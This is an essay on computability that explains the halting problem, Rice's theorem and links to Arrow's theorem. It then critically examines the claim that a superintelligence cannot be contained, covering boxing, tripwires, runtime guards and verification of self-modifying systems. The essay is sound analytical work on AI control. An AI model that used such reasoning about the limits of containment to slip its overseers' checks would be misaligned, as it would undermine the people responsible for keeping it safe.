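Turing did not ask in his paper whether a given program ever halts on a given input, nor did he use the word "halt". Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, traces the question to a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene, who stated that no algorithm can decide whether any given machine eventually stops. Martin Davis named the problem, probably in lectures the same year, and proved it undecidable in a 1958 book. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey wrote in 1965 that he had never seen a proof in print, but that Turing had once explained one to him.

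Lucas thinks it is wrong to credit Turing with the halting result, because printing and halting are different problems. If a machine prints a 0 at once and then begins a long calculation, it clearly prints a 0, but it may be very hard to tell whether it halts. Hamkins and Nenu agree that the proof is not in Turing's paper, but they think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the result, since anyone can translate one question into the other in a few lines. That seems right mathematically, if not historically, because whatever follows from the undecidability of one problem also follows from that of the other.

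The usual proof is shorter than any of Turing's. A program is a text, so it can serve as the input to a program, including itself. There is nothing odd about this, since a program that counts words can count the words in its own text. Now imagine a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text:

| | Text of P₁ | Text of P₂ | Text of P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | halts | runs for ever | halts |
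| P₂ | runs for ever | runs for ever | halts |
| P₃ | halts | halts | halts |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows what each program does with its own text. Reversing every entry on it gives "runs for ever, halts, runs for ever". No program in the table can have this row, because it differs from the first program's row in the first column, from the second program's row in the second, and so on. But a programmer with a perfect halting checker could easily write a program that has this row.

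1. Assume that there is a checker C. Its inputs are the text of any program and any input for that program. It always stops, and it correctly answers "halts" or "runs for ever".

2. Write a program Q whose input is the text of a program P. Q first uses C to find out whether P halts on its own text. If C answers "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If C answers "runs for ever", Q halts.

3. Run Q on its own text. If C answers that Q halts on this input, Q goes into its loop and runs for ever. If C answers that Q runs for ever, Q halts. C is wrong either way.

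4. Q consists of C and a few extra lines that anyone could write, so the only thing that can be at fault is the assumption that C exists.

The argument depends very little on the details of Turing machines. Boyer and Moore reported in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem* (1982) that a computer program had checked a version of the argument for programs in a form of the language LISP. They had first suggested some of the definitions and intermediate steps.

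The proof also shows how to construct, for any software offered as a halting checker, a program Q that the software either gets wrong or never answers. But Q depends on the checker, and a different checker may handle it correctly. No single case can defeat every checker, because the right answer for any one program and input is either "halts" or "runs for ever", and a program that always prints that answer, whatever it is given, gets the case right. Therefore only an infinite collection of questions can be undecidable.

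### Reduction

Most proofs of undecidability use a reduction instead of repeating the diagonal argument. The printing problem is a short example. Suppose a tool could determine whether any given program ever prints a 0. Given a program P and an input x, we can edit P so that it always runs on x, prints some other symbol wherever it would have printed a 0, and prints a single 0 just before it halts. The edited program prints a 0 if and only if P halts on x. The tool would therefore solve the halting problem, so the tool can't exist.

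The editing is mechanical and can be done without running P. If it required knowing whether P halts, the proof would fail.

The translation also has to lead from the problem already known to be undecidable to the new one. Translations in the other direction are easy to find and show very little. For example, the question of whether a text has exactly a hundred lines is decidable, but one can still translate it into a halting problem by writing a program that counts the lines and halts only if there are a hundred.

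### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same argument applies to almost every question about what programs do. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) worked with sets of numbers that a program can list and proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". For programs, this means that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. A semantic property depends only on which inputs a program halts on and what it outputs for them.

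If a checker could tell whether any given program outputs the square of its input, we could use it to find out whether a program P halts on an input x. We would write a new program T that takes a number n, runs P on x, ignores the result, and then outputs n × n. T outputs the square of its input if P halts on x, and outputs nothing if P runs for ever. The checker's answer about T would therefore reveal whether P halts on x.

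The same argument works for any semantic property that some programs have and others lack, not just squaring. Suppose a program that never halts on any input lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property, since a checker for one is also a checker for the other.) Choose a program B that has the property, and let T run P on x and then do whatever B does. T has the property if P halts on x, and lacks it if P runs for ever.

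T is a strange program, as programs produced by reductions often are. The squaring programs that people write in practice may be quite easy to recognise.

Rice's theorem does not cover syntactic properties, which depend on how a program is written. For example, we can decide whether a Turing machine has fewer than 100 states by counting the states in its table. This property is syntactic because two machines can behave identically even if one has 20 states and the other has 200.

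Some properties are neither semantic nor syntactic, because they concern what happens while the program runs. Rice's theorem does not settle these, so each must be examined separately. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College include the question of whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 squares of tape on a given input, which an algorithm can decide. A machine that stays within 500 squares has only finitely many combinations of symbols, state and position, so it must eventually halt or repeat a combination. If it repeats one, it will loop for ever. The algorithm therefore runs the machine until it halts, repeats a combination, or uses a 501st square.

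| Question about a Turing machine | What it depends on | Can an algorithm always decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have fewer than 100 states? | How it is written | Yes, by counting |
| Does it output the square of every input? | Input and output | No, by Rice's theorem |
| Does it use more than 500 squares on this input? | How it runs | Yes, by running it |
| Does it ever enter a certain state on this input? | How it runs | No, by reduction from halting |

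A syntactic test can still guarantee a semantic property. A program that runs from top to bottom, with no loops or jumps back, must halt if each instruction does, and one can check for loops and jumps by reading the code. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the test misses many other programs that halt.

### Confirming that a program halts

If a program halts, anyone can confirm it by running the program and waiting. The University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* call this a recognition method, which eventually answers "yes" whenever that is correct but may run forever otherwise. A decision method always stops with a correct answer, and none exists for halting.

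Non-halting does not even have a recognition method. If it did, one could run that method alongside the program itself. Either the program would halt or the method would confirm that it never will, so the two together would decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

Goldbach's conjecture illustrates the difference. Christian Goldbach proposed in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt if it finds an exception. If the conjecture is false, the program will eventually halt. If it is true, the program will run for ever, but an observer would need a proof to know that, because watching the program shows only that it has found no exception so far.

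The observer also cannot calculate how long to wait. If an algorithm could work out, from a program and its input, a number of steps within which the program would halt if it ever halts, one could run the program for that many steps and learn whether it ever halts. This would solve the halting problem.

Some cases of non-halting are easy to confirm. Hamkins and Nenu point out that a program that returns to exactly the same situation will repeat itself for ever, and an observer can recognise this when it happens. The difficulty comes from programs that may run for ever without repeating themselves, such as a search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture.

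The same asymmetry applies to any claim that a program will never do some recognisable thing, such as print a 0. A single 0 refutes the claim, but no general method can confirm it whenever it is true. Turing's question of whether a machine will print digits for ever is harder, because waiting cannot settle it either way. A machine might print a million digits and then no more, or print nothing for a year and then start again. Emil Post suspected in 1947 that this problem is strictly harder than the printing problem, and Lucas gives a proof. Even a computer with access to a perfect halting checker could not solve it in general.

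### What the result leaves open

The checker in the proof must handle every program and input, always answer, and never make a mistake. Turing's result does not rule out many checkers that relax these requirements slightly.

People can still prove things about particular programs. Turing remarked in a footnote that one can often show that certain classes of machines are circle-free. He also thought that, as far as anyone knew, any given number of cases could be settled, though not by a single process. After enough of them, "an essentially new method is necessary". A fixed set of axioms is not enough for every case either. If some set of true axioms could prove, for each program that runs for ever, that it never halts, a computer could recognise every such program by listing all the proofs from those axioms, and no method can do that.

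A checker may also answer "unknown". The simplest useful one runs a program for up to a million steps, answers "halts" if it halts and "runs for ever" if it repeats an earlier state, and otherwise answers "unknown". It always stops and is never wrong. The diagonal argument still applies to such checkers, but it shows only that each must answer "unknown" for some program. Let C be such a checker, and write Q as before, except that Q also halts if C answers "unknown". When Q runs on its own text, C cannot answer "halts", because Q would then loop, or "runs for ever", because Q would then halt. So C must answer "unknown", and Q halts. Anyone who knows that C never errs can therefore work out an answer that C does not give. This reasoning is mechanical enough for a programmer to add the case to C, but the same argument then produces another program for which the improved checker must answer "unknown".

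If it is important never to approve a bad program, a checker can treat "unknown" as a rejection, so that its only mistakes are rejections of good programs. Many programming languages do this with types, which are labels that distinguish, for instance, numbers from text. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it might try to multiply a word by a number. The type checker also rejects some programs that would never do so, but programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite the program. A checker that rejected every program would be safe but useless, so the value of this approach depends on how many good programs the checker rejects.

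Finally, one can restrict the programs. The proof requires the checker to handle Q, and a restricted class may not include it. Halting is decidable for machines with a fixed amount of memory, for the same reason as in the example with 500 squares, although there may be far too many possible situations to go through. If a language allows only loops with fixed bounds, every program in it halts, so no checker is needed.

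### A single machine and all its inputs

The difficulty of deciding whether a program halts goes away for many programs when there is only one to check. For example, nobody needs a general method to see that the machine that prints 010101… never halts. But the difficulty remains if the one program is universal.

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. A fixed interpreter U receives the text of a program P and an input x, and does what P would do with x. U halts on this pair if and only if P halts on x. Even a checker that worked only for U, on all of U's inputs, would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, so it cannot exist. Davis proved a version of this in his 1958 book, showing that there is a single Turing machine whose halting problem is undecidable.

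Even an engineer who wrote every line of U and proved that it always follows the instructions it receives can't tell from that alone whether it will halt on a given input. If the input is the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, the engineer has to settle the conjecture to find out. With another input, the engineer would have to solve some other problem.

The undecidable task is to determine, for each of U's infinitely many inputs, whether U halts. Whether U halts on one particular input is a single question, as is whether at least one input makes U print a 0, and Turing's result does not show that either is unanswerable. If U is an interpreter, the answer to the second is yes, because anyone can give it a program that prints a 0.

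## Whether the two theorems share a structure

*What Do Goedel's Theorem and Arrow's Theorem Have in Common*, by Svítek, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, reports that Arrow suspected a similarity between his theorem and Gödel's and asked whether anyone could describe it precisely. The question also matters for Turing's result, which implies a form of Gödel's theorem: no fixed set of true axioms can settle, for every program, whether it halts.

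Svítek and colleagues consider Arrow's and Gödel's theorems "very different" in their formulations and proofs, but suggest that both impossibilities disappear if probabilities are allowed. For Arrow's theorem, each person compares the options with lotteries between a very good and a very bad outcome, which gives every option a numerical utility. The group then picks the option with the largest product of utilities, each measured from the status quo. For Gödel's theorem, people test a statement about all numbers on one number at a time and, after n successes, give it a probability of 1 − 1/n.

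These remedies have little in common. Lotteries supply information that rankings leave out, which is a familiar way around Arrow's theorem. Testing cases replaces proof, the subject of Gödel's theorem, with confidence. Svítek and colleagues say that their result "just scratches the surface".

### A common framework

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, made a more ambitious attempt. They defined a general object, the Self-Reference System, with four parts:

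| Part | For Gödel's theorem | For Arrow's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions | Formulas of arithmetic with at most one free variable | Profiles |
| Constants | Natural numbers | Rankings, plus one extra element that stands for any cycle |
| Encoding, from expressions to constants | The code number of the shortest equivalent formula | The aggregation rule |
| Application of an expression to a constant | Put the number in place of the variable | Merge the ranking into one chosen voter's ranking |

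An expression can be applied to its own code. In arithmetic, this turns a formula about numbers into a statement about the formula's own number. In an election, the collective ranking is the code for a profile, the set of all voters' ballots. Applying a profile to its own code merges the collective ranking back into one voter's ranking.

Livson and Prokopenko find that both theorems lack a "consistency-respecting" expression, one that can detect contradictions from codes alone. Two profiles are inconsistent if at least one voter reverses a strict preference between them, and contradictory if every voter does. A consistency-respecting expression must give inconsistent results for contradictory profiles, and may give inconsistent results only for inconsistent ones. The definition for arithmetic is similar, with "this statement is provable" as the expression. Gödel's theorem implies that this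 expression cannot be consistency-respecting if the axioms settle every statement.

The argument for Arrow's theorem begins with a proof that any rule with weak Pareto, IIA and no dictator turns some pair of contradictory profiles into cycles. Both profiles then have the same code, so a consistency-respecting expression would give the same result for both. Because the profiles contradict each other, that result would have to be inconsistent with itself. Each profile would then have to be inconsistent with itself too, which is impossible.

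This last step works whenever two contradictory profiles have the same result, even if that result isn't a cycle. Suppose Ruth ranks A, B, C and Sam ranks C, B, A, then they swap. The Borda count gives every option two points both times, so it has no consistency-respecting expression either, even though it never produces a cycle. With an even number of voters, the same is true of any rule that treats voters alike. The shared property therefore shows that a rule discards information about the voters, but it doesn't identify the conflict that Arrow discovered.

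Fixed points, which are expressions that an operation leaves unchanged, also play opposite roles. Gödel's proof needs a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not provable, and this fixed point leads to incompleteness. In an election, a voter is a dictator exactly when merging the collective ranking into that voter's own ranking never changes it. The fixed point here is the dictator, and if the collective ranking always copies the dictator's, a consistency-respecting expression does exist. Livson and Prokopenko acknowledge that fixed points can either cause or prevent what they call incomputability.

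Livson and Prokopenko also make a mistake on the arithmetic side, where they claim that every predicate has a fixed point in their system. This is a standard lemma when each sentence has its own code number, but they give all equivalent sentences the same number. All sentences that the axioms refute therefore share one number, say k. A fixed point of "x equals k" would be a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own number is k. If the axioms refute this sentence, its number is k, so they also prove it. If they don't refute it, its number is not k, and simple arithmetic then refutes it. So if the axioms are consistent, no such sentence can exist. Gödel's theorem still holds, because his sentence is about provability, and equivalent sentences are either all provable or all unprovable.

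"Incomputability" also has an unusual meaning in this framework. Something is computable if an expression can recover certain information from codes, and the definition doesn't mention algorithms. In Turing's sense, every aggregation rule for a fixed, finite number of voters and options is computable, because someone could write it out as a table. With two voters and three options, the table has 13² = 169 rows.

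The first version of the paper, from April 2025, "recasts Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as incomputability in the Gödelian sense", and Livson and Prokopenko concluded that they had confirmed a long-standing conjecture. But Arrow had left only a question about a resemblance, with no precise statement to confirm. In the November 2025 version, whose new title begins *Comparing and Contrasting*, they still express both theorems in the same framework, and a dictator is still a fixed point, but they no longer equate the two results, which makes their claim much easier to defend. They also shortened "general theory of Incomputability" to "general theory", and they explain that "self-reference" is mainly there as motivation, since trivial systems with no real self-reference fit the definition.

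### Two voters and three options

Arrow's theorem already holds for two voters and three options, and this case is small enough to check completely. If ties are excluded, each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 36 profiles. A rule assigns one of six collective rankings to each profile, so there are 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸.

IIA and weak Pareto reduce this number to 2⁶ = 64. Under IIA, the collective order of A and B can depend only on how Ruth and Sam order A and B. If they agree, weak Pareto requires the collective order to match theirs. They can disagree in two ways, and the rule can favour either option in each case, so there are two binary choices for each of the three pairs. In two of the 64 candidates, Ruth or Sam is a dictator. Each of the other 62 produces a cycle for some profile. For example, suppose Ruth decides between A and B and between B and C, while Sam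 decides between A and C. If Ruth ranks A, B, C and Sam ranks C, B, A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin used a computer to check this case in 2009. As *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) recounts, they wrote the conditions as a formula with yes-or-no variables and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. The solver showed that none exist in less than a second on a desktop computer. Another program listed the rules that remain when dictators are allowed, and found only two. Tang and Lin then proved by hand that the impossibility extends from this case to all larger finite numbers of voters and options. Their computer results also led them to a new theorem that implies both Arrow's theorem and Wilson's theorem about rules without weak Pareto.

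Some theorems about voting are harder to check. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) includes one that needs at least 11 voters, because the Split Cycle method meets all its conditions with fewer. With that many voters, a direct search over profiles is infeasible. Hervé Moulin proved that no rule for four or more options and at least 25 voters can both elect any option that beats every other in pairwise votes and ensure that nobody gains by not voting. With three options, a rule can do both. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) therefore treats the numbers of voters and options as implicit conditions of such theorems.

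Turing's result has no small case of this kind, because only an infinite collection of questions can be undecidable. For any finite list of programs and inputs, there is a program that stores the right answers, even if nobody knows which one it is.

The usual proof of the halting result also runs a program on its own text, and nothing in Arrow's proof corresponds to this. Voters rank the options, and no ranking contains a description of the rule that combines the rankings. Livson and Prokopenko call a Condorcet cycle self-referential because transitivity turns it into the claim that each option is better than itself. That claim compares an option with itself, but the option doesn't receive its own description as the program does.

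Arrow's theorem also rules out more than algorithms, because for a finite electorate no function at all meets its conditions. Svítek and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as showing that no algorithm can turn people's preferences into a fair group decision. A function that answers every halting question correctly does exist, because each program either halts on a given input or does not. Turing's result implies only that no algorithm computes this function. Even a device that answered every halting question could not find an aggregation rule that meets Arrow's conditions, because no such rule exists.

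### Infinite electorates

The two theorems do connect when there are infinitely many voters. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that an infinite electorate can have a rule that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, although *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023) suggests that Julian Blau may deserve some of the credit.

Such a rule starts from a collection of winning groups with these properties:

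- For any group, either the group or everyone outside it is winning, but not both.
- The voters that two winning groups have in common also form a winning group.
- A winning group is still winning if more voters join it.
- No finite group is winning.

Mathematicians call this collection a non-principal ultrafilter. The rule puts x above y if the voters who prefer x form a winning group. If one winning group prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, the voters who belong to both groups prefer A to C and also form a winning group, so no cycle can arise. Majority rule allows cycles because the voters shared by two majorities may not be a majority themselves. In the cycle of Ruth, Sam and Tom, only Ruth belongs to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C.

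No collection has all these properties when there are finitely many voters, because the whole electorate would be both winning and finite. When there are infinitely many voters, the axiom of choice implies that such collections exist, but the proof doesn't show how to work out which groups are winning.

A reduction from the halting problem shows why such a rule is hard to use. Suppose the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let P be any program. Voter n prefers A to B if P is still running after n steps, and B to A if it has halted, so anyone can find voter n's preference by running P for n steps. If P never halts, every voter prefers A, so the collective ranking puts A above B. If P halts, only finitely many voters prefer A, and since a finite group never wins, the ranking puts B above A. An algorithm that computed the collective order of A and B for every such profile would therefore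 solve the halting problem.

H. Reiju Mihara proved in 1997 that requiring computability rules out Fishburn's way around Arrow's theorem. According to Livson and Prokopenko's summary, he required only that an algorithm be able to find the collective order of any two options.

Eastaugh studied the connection through reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms are required to prove a theorem. Arrow's theorem is "essentially a result in finitary combinatorics", but Fishburn's requires much stronger axioms. For electorates whose voters can be numbered, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to a set of axioms called ACA₀, given a weaker base theory called RCA₀. Roughly speaking, RCA₀ covers mathematics that algorithms can carry out, while ACA₀ also guarantees sets that no algorithm can compute, such as the set of programs that halt. Eastaugh also describes a computable infinite society in which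 every non-dictatorial rule that meets Arrow's other conditions could be used to solve the halting problem.

Arrow's theorem and the halting result are mathematically linked, but only through an exception to Arrow's theorem that requires infinitely many voters. Economists do use infinite societies in their models. For a finite group of people, Arrow's theorem has nothing to do with halting.

### Giving up a condition or leaving cases undecided

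The contrast between a trade-off theorem and an undecidability theorem is not absolute. One can also state Turing's result as a conflict between the conditions on a halting checker, and a committee can respond to Arrow's theorem by leaving some cases undecided. For example, with three voters, three options and no ties, the committee could use majority voting and declare "no ranking" for the 12 of the 216 profiles that produce a cycle.

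The undecided cases differ, though, in whether further research can settle more of them. The committee can list all 12 profiles in advance, but research will not remove any of them, because they follow from majority voting itself. If the committee finds them unacceptable, it has to give up a different condition, such as IIA. In contrast, anyone with a halting checker that never errs but sometimes answers "unknown" can always improve it to settle another case.

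Anyone who argues from Arrow's theorem to a limit on AI therefore needs to explain why each condition is worth keeping, and anyone who argues from Turing's result needs to explain why a checker that leaves some programs undecided would not be good enough. More intelligence or computing power may help with the undecided programs, since a better mathematician can prove that more of them halt or run for ever. But it cannot help anyone find a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions for a finite group, because no such rule exists.

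## The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

The best-known attempt to derive a limit on AI from Turing's result concerns superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) claimed that no algorithm can stop such a system from harming people while leaving it otherwise free to act. The journal version (2021) kept the theorem and its proof but narrowed the claim from containment to "total containment".

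Bostrom had listed many ways to control a superintelligence and found weaknesses in all of them. Some limit what it can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world or setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. Others try to give it good goals. Alfonseca and colleagues looked for a more general obstacle. They assumed that people had already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language, and asked whether this would guarantee containment.

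### The proof

In this argument, a superintelligent machine runs a program R, which receives the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing the machine requires two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D will harm humans, and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm and lets R run if and only if the answer is "false".

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. It uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program T and an input I, and has two lines:

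1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, because only then does it reach its second line. An algorithm for Harm would have to be right about HaltHarm for every T and I, so it would also determine whether T halts on I. Turing's result rules this out, so no algorithm computes Harm. This is Theorem 1, and the proof is correct.

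Because R and D are arbitrarily complex, Alfonseca and colleagues then assume (Assumption 2) that R can simulate a universal machine and that its possible inputs include all those a universal machine can take. They also assume that the language of R contains at least one operation like HarmHumans(). They conclude (Corollary 3) that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no algorithm computes Control.

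Corollary 3 does not need Assumption 2. Control blocks HaltHarm exactly when T halts on I, so an algorithm for Control would solve the halting problem whether or not any superintelligence exists. HaltHarm is not intelligent, and it would be easy to write for a computer that can fire a weapon. The assumption matters only for the claim in the paper's title, which is about superintelligence rather than programs in general.

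To get from Theorem 1 to the conclusion that nobody can contain a superintelligence, one needs four premises:

1. Harm is a yes-or-no property of a program and its input.
2. A safe controller must allow every harmless run, and must decide in advance.
3. If no algorithm can check all programs, nobody can check the system that people actually build.
4. A superintelligence is universal in a sense that makes its harmfulness depend on whether other programs halt.

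### Premise 1: harm is a yes-or-no property

Alfonseca and colleagues do not define harm. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property harms them, and how likely an injury must be before an action counts as harmful. Almost any action could hurt somebody, so a machine that avoided every possible harm could do almost nothing.

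The theorem holds even though "harm" is vague. The proof needs only one act that clearly harms people and one that clearly does not. HaltHarm either commits the harmful act or goes on calculating in isolation, so no algorithm can apply any precise definition of harm that classifies both cases correctly. Counting inaction as harm, as Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics does, makes little difference. If a machine that calculates for ever harms people by failing to help them, we can replace HarmHumans() with a helpful act. The new program is then harmful if and only if T runs for ever, which is just as undecidable.

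A more serious problem is that harm depends on the world as well as on the program. Harm(R, D) has a definite value only if D includes everything that affects the consequences, which is presumably why D is the whole state of the world. Real systems receive only limited inputs, such as text and camera images. The same program with the same input might recommend a dose of medicine that cures one patient and kills another. A checker given only the program and that input could not tell the two cases apart, even with unlimited computing power. Missing information of this kind will probably cause many more failures than undecidability.

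### Premise 2: a safe controller must allow every harmless run

Control requires an algorithm that always reaches a decision, never allows a harmful run, and never blocks a harmless one. Theorem 1 shows only that no algorithm can meet all three requirements. Any two are easy to meet. Blocking every run meets the first two, and allowing every run meets the first and third. A controller that simulates R in isolation, and decides once the simulation ends or causes harm, meets the last two but may never decide.

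Even with unlimited time, no method can confirm every harmless case. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives the general rule that no method can confirm every case of non-halting, so none can do so for any problem to which non-halting reduces. The rule applies here because HaltHarm is harmless exactly when T runs for ever. A more powerful controller would not help if the systems it checks are equally powerful. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) points out that a machine with a device that answers every ordinary halting question still can't decide halting for other machines with the same device.

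But "every safe program" is a strong demand. Someone who mainly wants to prevent harm can let the controller block some harmless runs, just as a type checker rejects some harmless programs. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026), which applies the idea to physics, describes this as trading "expressive flexibility for reliability".

The harm from indecision depends on the case. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already used a reduction from halting to show that a computer-controlled agent cannot always predict whether a piece of software will operate a certain switch. The agent must sometimes err or fail to decide, and in the paper's example, failing to decide can mean the indefinite detention of an innocent person. With a boxed superintelligence, the main loss is the work the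 system would have done, which could still be a great deal. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that the most secure box might make the system useless, and Fox, following David Chalmers, notes that a machine with no information about the real world can't help with any real problem.

Theorem 1 leaves open the practical question of whether some controller can block every harmful run and still allow enough useful ones. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is more pessimistic about this tradeoff. He argues that each containment method, from boxing to planning only a limited number of steps ahead, gives up generality, speed or the exactness of the guarantee. He calls these "mandatory structural sacrifices", and they are mandatory, but programmers routinely make similar ones.

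Control must also decide before R runs, but many safety devices don't. A guard could let HaltHarm run and intercept the call to HarmHumans() if it ever comes. If T never halts, the guard never has to act. The guard prevents all harm and leaves harmless runs alone, without solving the halting problem. Bostrom's tripwires, which Alfonseca and colleagues include in their table of control methods, are devices of this kind.

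The guard's usual difficulty is recognising a harmful act when the system is about to commit it, rather than predicting whether a calculation will end. Recognising harm is easy if the act is a routine called HarmHumans(), but much harder if it is an email that persuades somebody else to do the damage. The halting problem can still arise if the system's output is itself a program that other people will run without a guard.

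### Premise 3: what holds for all programs holds for the actual system

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in February 2021, a month after the journal version came out. It points out that engineers need to analyse particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, it is easy to predict what a program will do if it prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that programs behave as intended, have done this for an operating system. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no general method can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

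All this is true, but it does not fully answer Alfonseca and colleagues, because the halting problem is undecidable even for a single universal machine whose inputs vary. In the proof of Theorem 1, R is always HaltHarm, a very short program, and only T and I vary. The proof therefore establishes more than the theorem states, because it shows that even for this one program, no algorithm can tell which inputs lead to harm. CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes "deliberate effort", but the effort is small, since a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture needs only a few lines.

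However, anyone who reads HaltHarm can see that it is not harmless on every input, because it will harm people if someone gives it a program that halts at once. Sorting its inputs into safe and unsafe ones is undecidable, but a sensible controller would refuse to run HaltHarm at all and so would not need to sort them.

An AI system also may not remain the program that engineers checked. Gumbau Mezquita grants that one can, in principle, check a fixed finite system at one moment. But he proves that no algorithm can determine in general, from a system's certified safety today, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. This is a problem for anyone who checks a system only once. A controller could instead check each new version before the system adopts it, and refuse any change that it can't verify. It would refuse some harmless improvements, which is the same drawback as before.

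### Premise 4: a superintelligence is universal in the needed sense

CSER also argues that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Its reply depends mostly on this second point, because the behavior of a particular program across its inputs can be as undecidable as HaltHarm.

Alfonseca and colleagues defend the assumption of universality with Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine". This makes it a modest assumption, because almost anything that can follow instructions and take notes qualifies, if we ignore limits on paper and time. CSER uses the same remark to object that people are universal in this sense too, but we would hardly call them "unpredictable in principle", because they act for reasons rather than carrying out procedures at random.

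Assumption 2 is also too weak to support the conclusion about a particular superintelligence. It requires that R can simulate any program and that R's language contains a harmful operation, but it does not require the two to be connected. Suppose a system runs any program its users send, in isolation as HaltHarm does, and shows a green light if the program halts. Its programming language has a command that fires a weapon, but the system's own code never uses it. This system meets every part of Assumption 2, yet it never harms anyone, provided the green light is harmless, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code. No algorithm can predict for every input whether the light will come on, but this does not make the system unsafe.

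For harm to be undecidable, a programmer must be able to construct from T and I an input on which R harms people if and only if T halts on I. CSER therefore asks for more than is necessary. A system may run arbitrary programs, as coding assistants do, as long as nothing those programs do can lead it to a harmful act. It may also rewrite itself every day, if a checker confirms each time that this condition still holds. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing thus seems too strong.

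In a useful system, though, harm might well depend on whether a calculation halts. Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant and accepts instructions such as "when this calculation finishes, open the valve". If opening the valve would poison someone, the instruction is harmful if and only if the calculation halts. This example is less artificial than HaltHarm, because general-purpose agents will often have to act on the results of long calculations. The designers could still prevent the poisoning by putting a guard on the valve.

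Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that programs and inputs could be restricted, and argue that this would not help. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They expect a superintelligence to be written in a general programming language and to take the state of the world as its input, which they think is unavoidable if it is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering and does not follow from computability theory. A general programming language can also express many programs that are easy to verify.

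The weaker part of CSER's reply is the phrase "in principle". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Fox quotes, says that "we would be toast" if we had to control an intelligent machine that somebody handed to us, but that fortunately we get to design it. Fox is less reassured, because developers train deep learning systems instead of writing their routines one by one, and he regards many of today's models as black boxes. He fears that if more accurate models really are harder to understand, the more powerful systems of the future will also be black boxes, perhaps so opaque that they "may as well have descended from outer space". Nobody can simply decide that such a system will not connect its calculations to harmful acts. This is the best reason to doubt that CSER's solution will be available in practice, but it follows from how people currently build AI, not from Turing's theorem.

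### Whether Rice's theorem covers containment

Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, but they state it too broadly. They write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and give "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples. But the number of states in a Turing machine is a non-trivial property, and it can be found by counting. Fox tries to work out what follows when the theorem is stated correctly.

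Fox distinguishes properties, which are sets of functions, from traits, which are sets of machines. A trait is semantic if, whenever one machine has it, every machine that computes the same function has it too. Otherwise he calls it syntactic. His use of "syntactic" is broader than usual because it covers how a program runs, such as how much time or memory it needs, as well as how it is written.

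Rice's theorem carries over to any semantic trait that some machines have and others lack, because each such trait corresponds to a property of functions. For syntactic traits the theorem gives no answer either way. Having ten states is decidable. Having an even number of states and halting on every input is not, because we can add an unused state to any machine with an odd number, and a checker for this trait would then tell us whether any machine always halts. (Fox's own example fixes the number of states, but his proof assumes without justification that separate checkers for each number yield a single checker for all of them.)

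His Theorem 8 covers some of the remaining traits, those that would be semantic except for a finite number of extra machines. Such a trait is undecidable if it includes at least one machine along with all its equivalents. If a checker for it existed, we could give the checker a list of the extra machines to exclude, and it would then decide a semantic trait, which Rice's theorem forbids.

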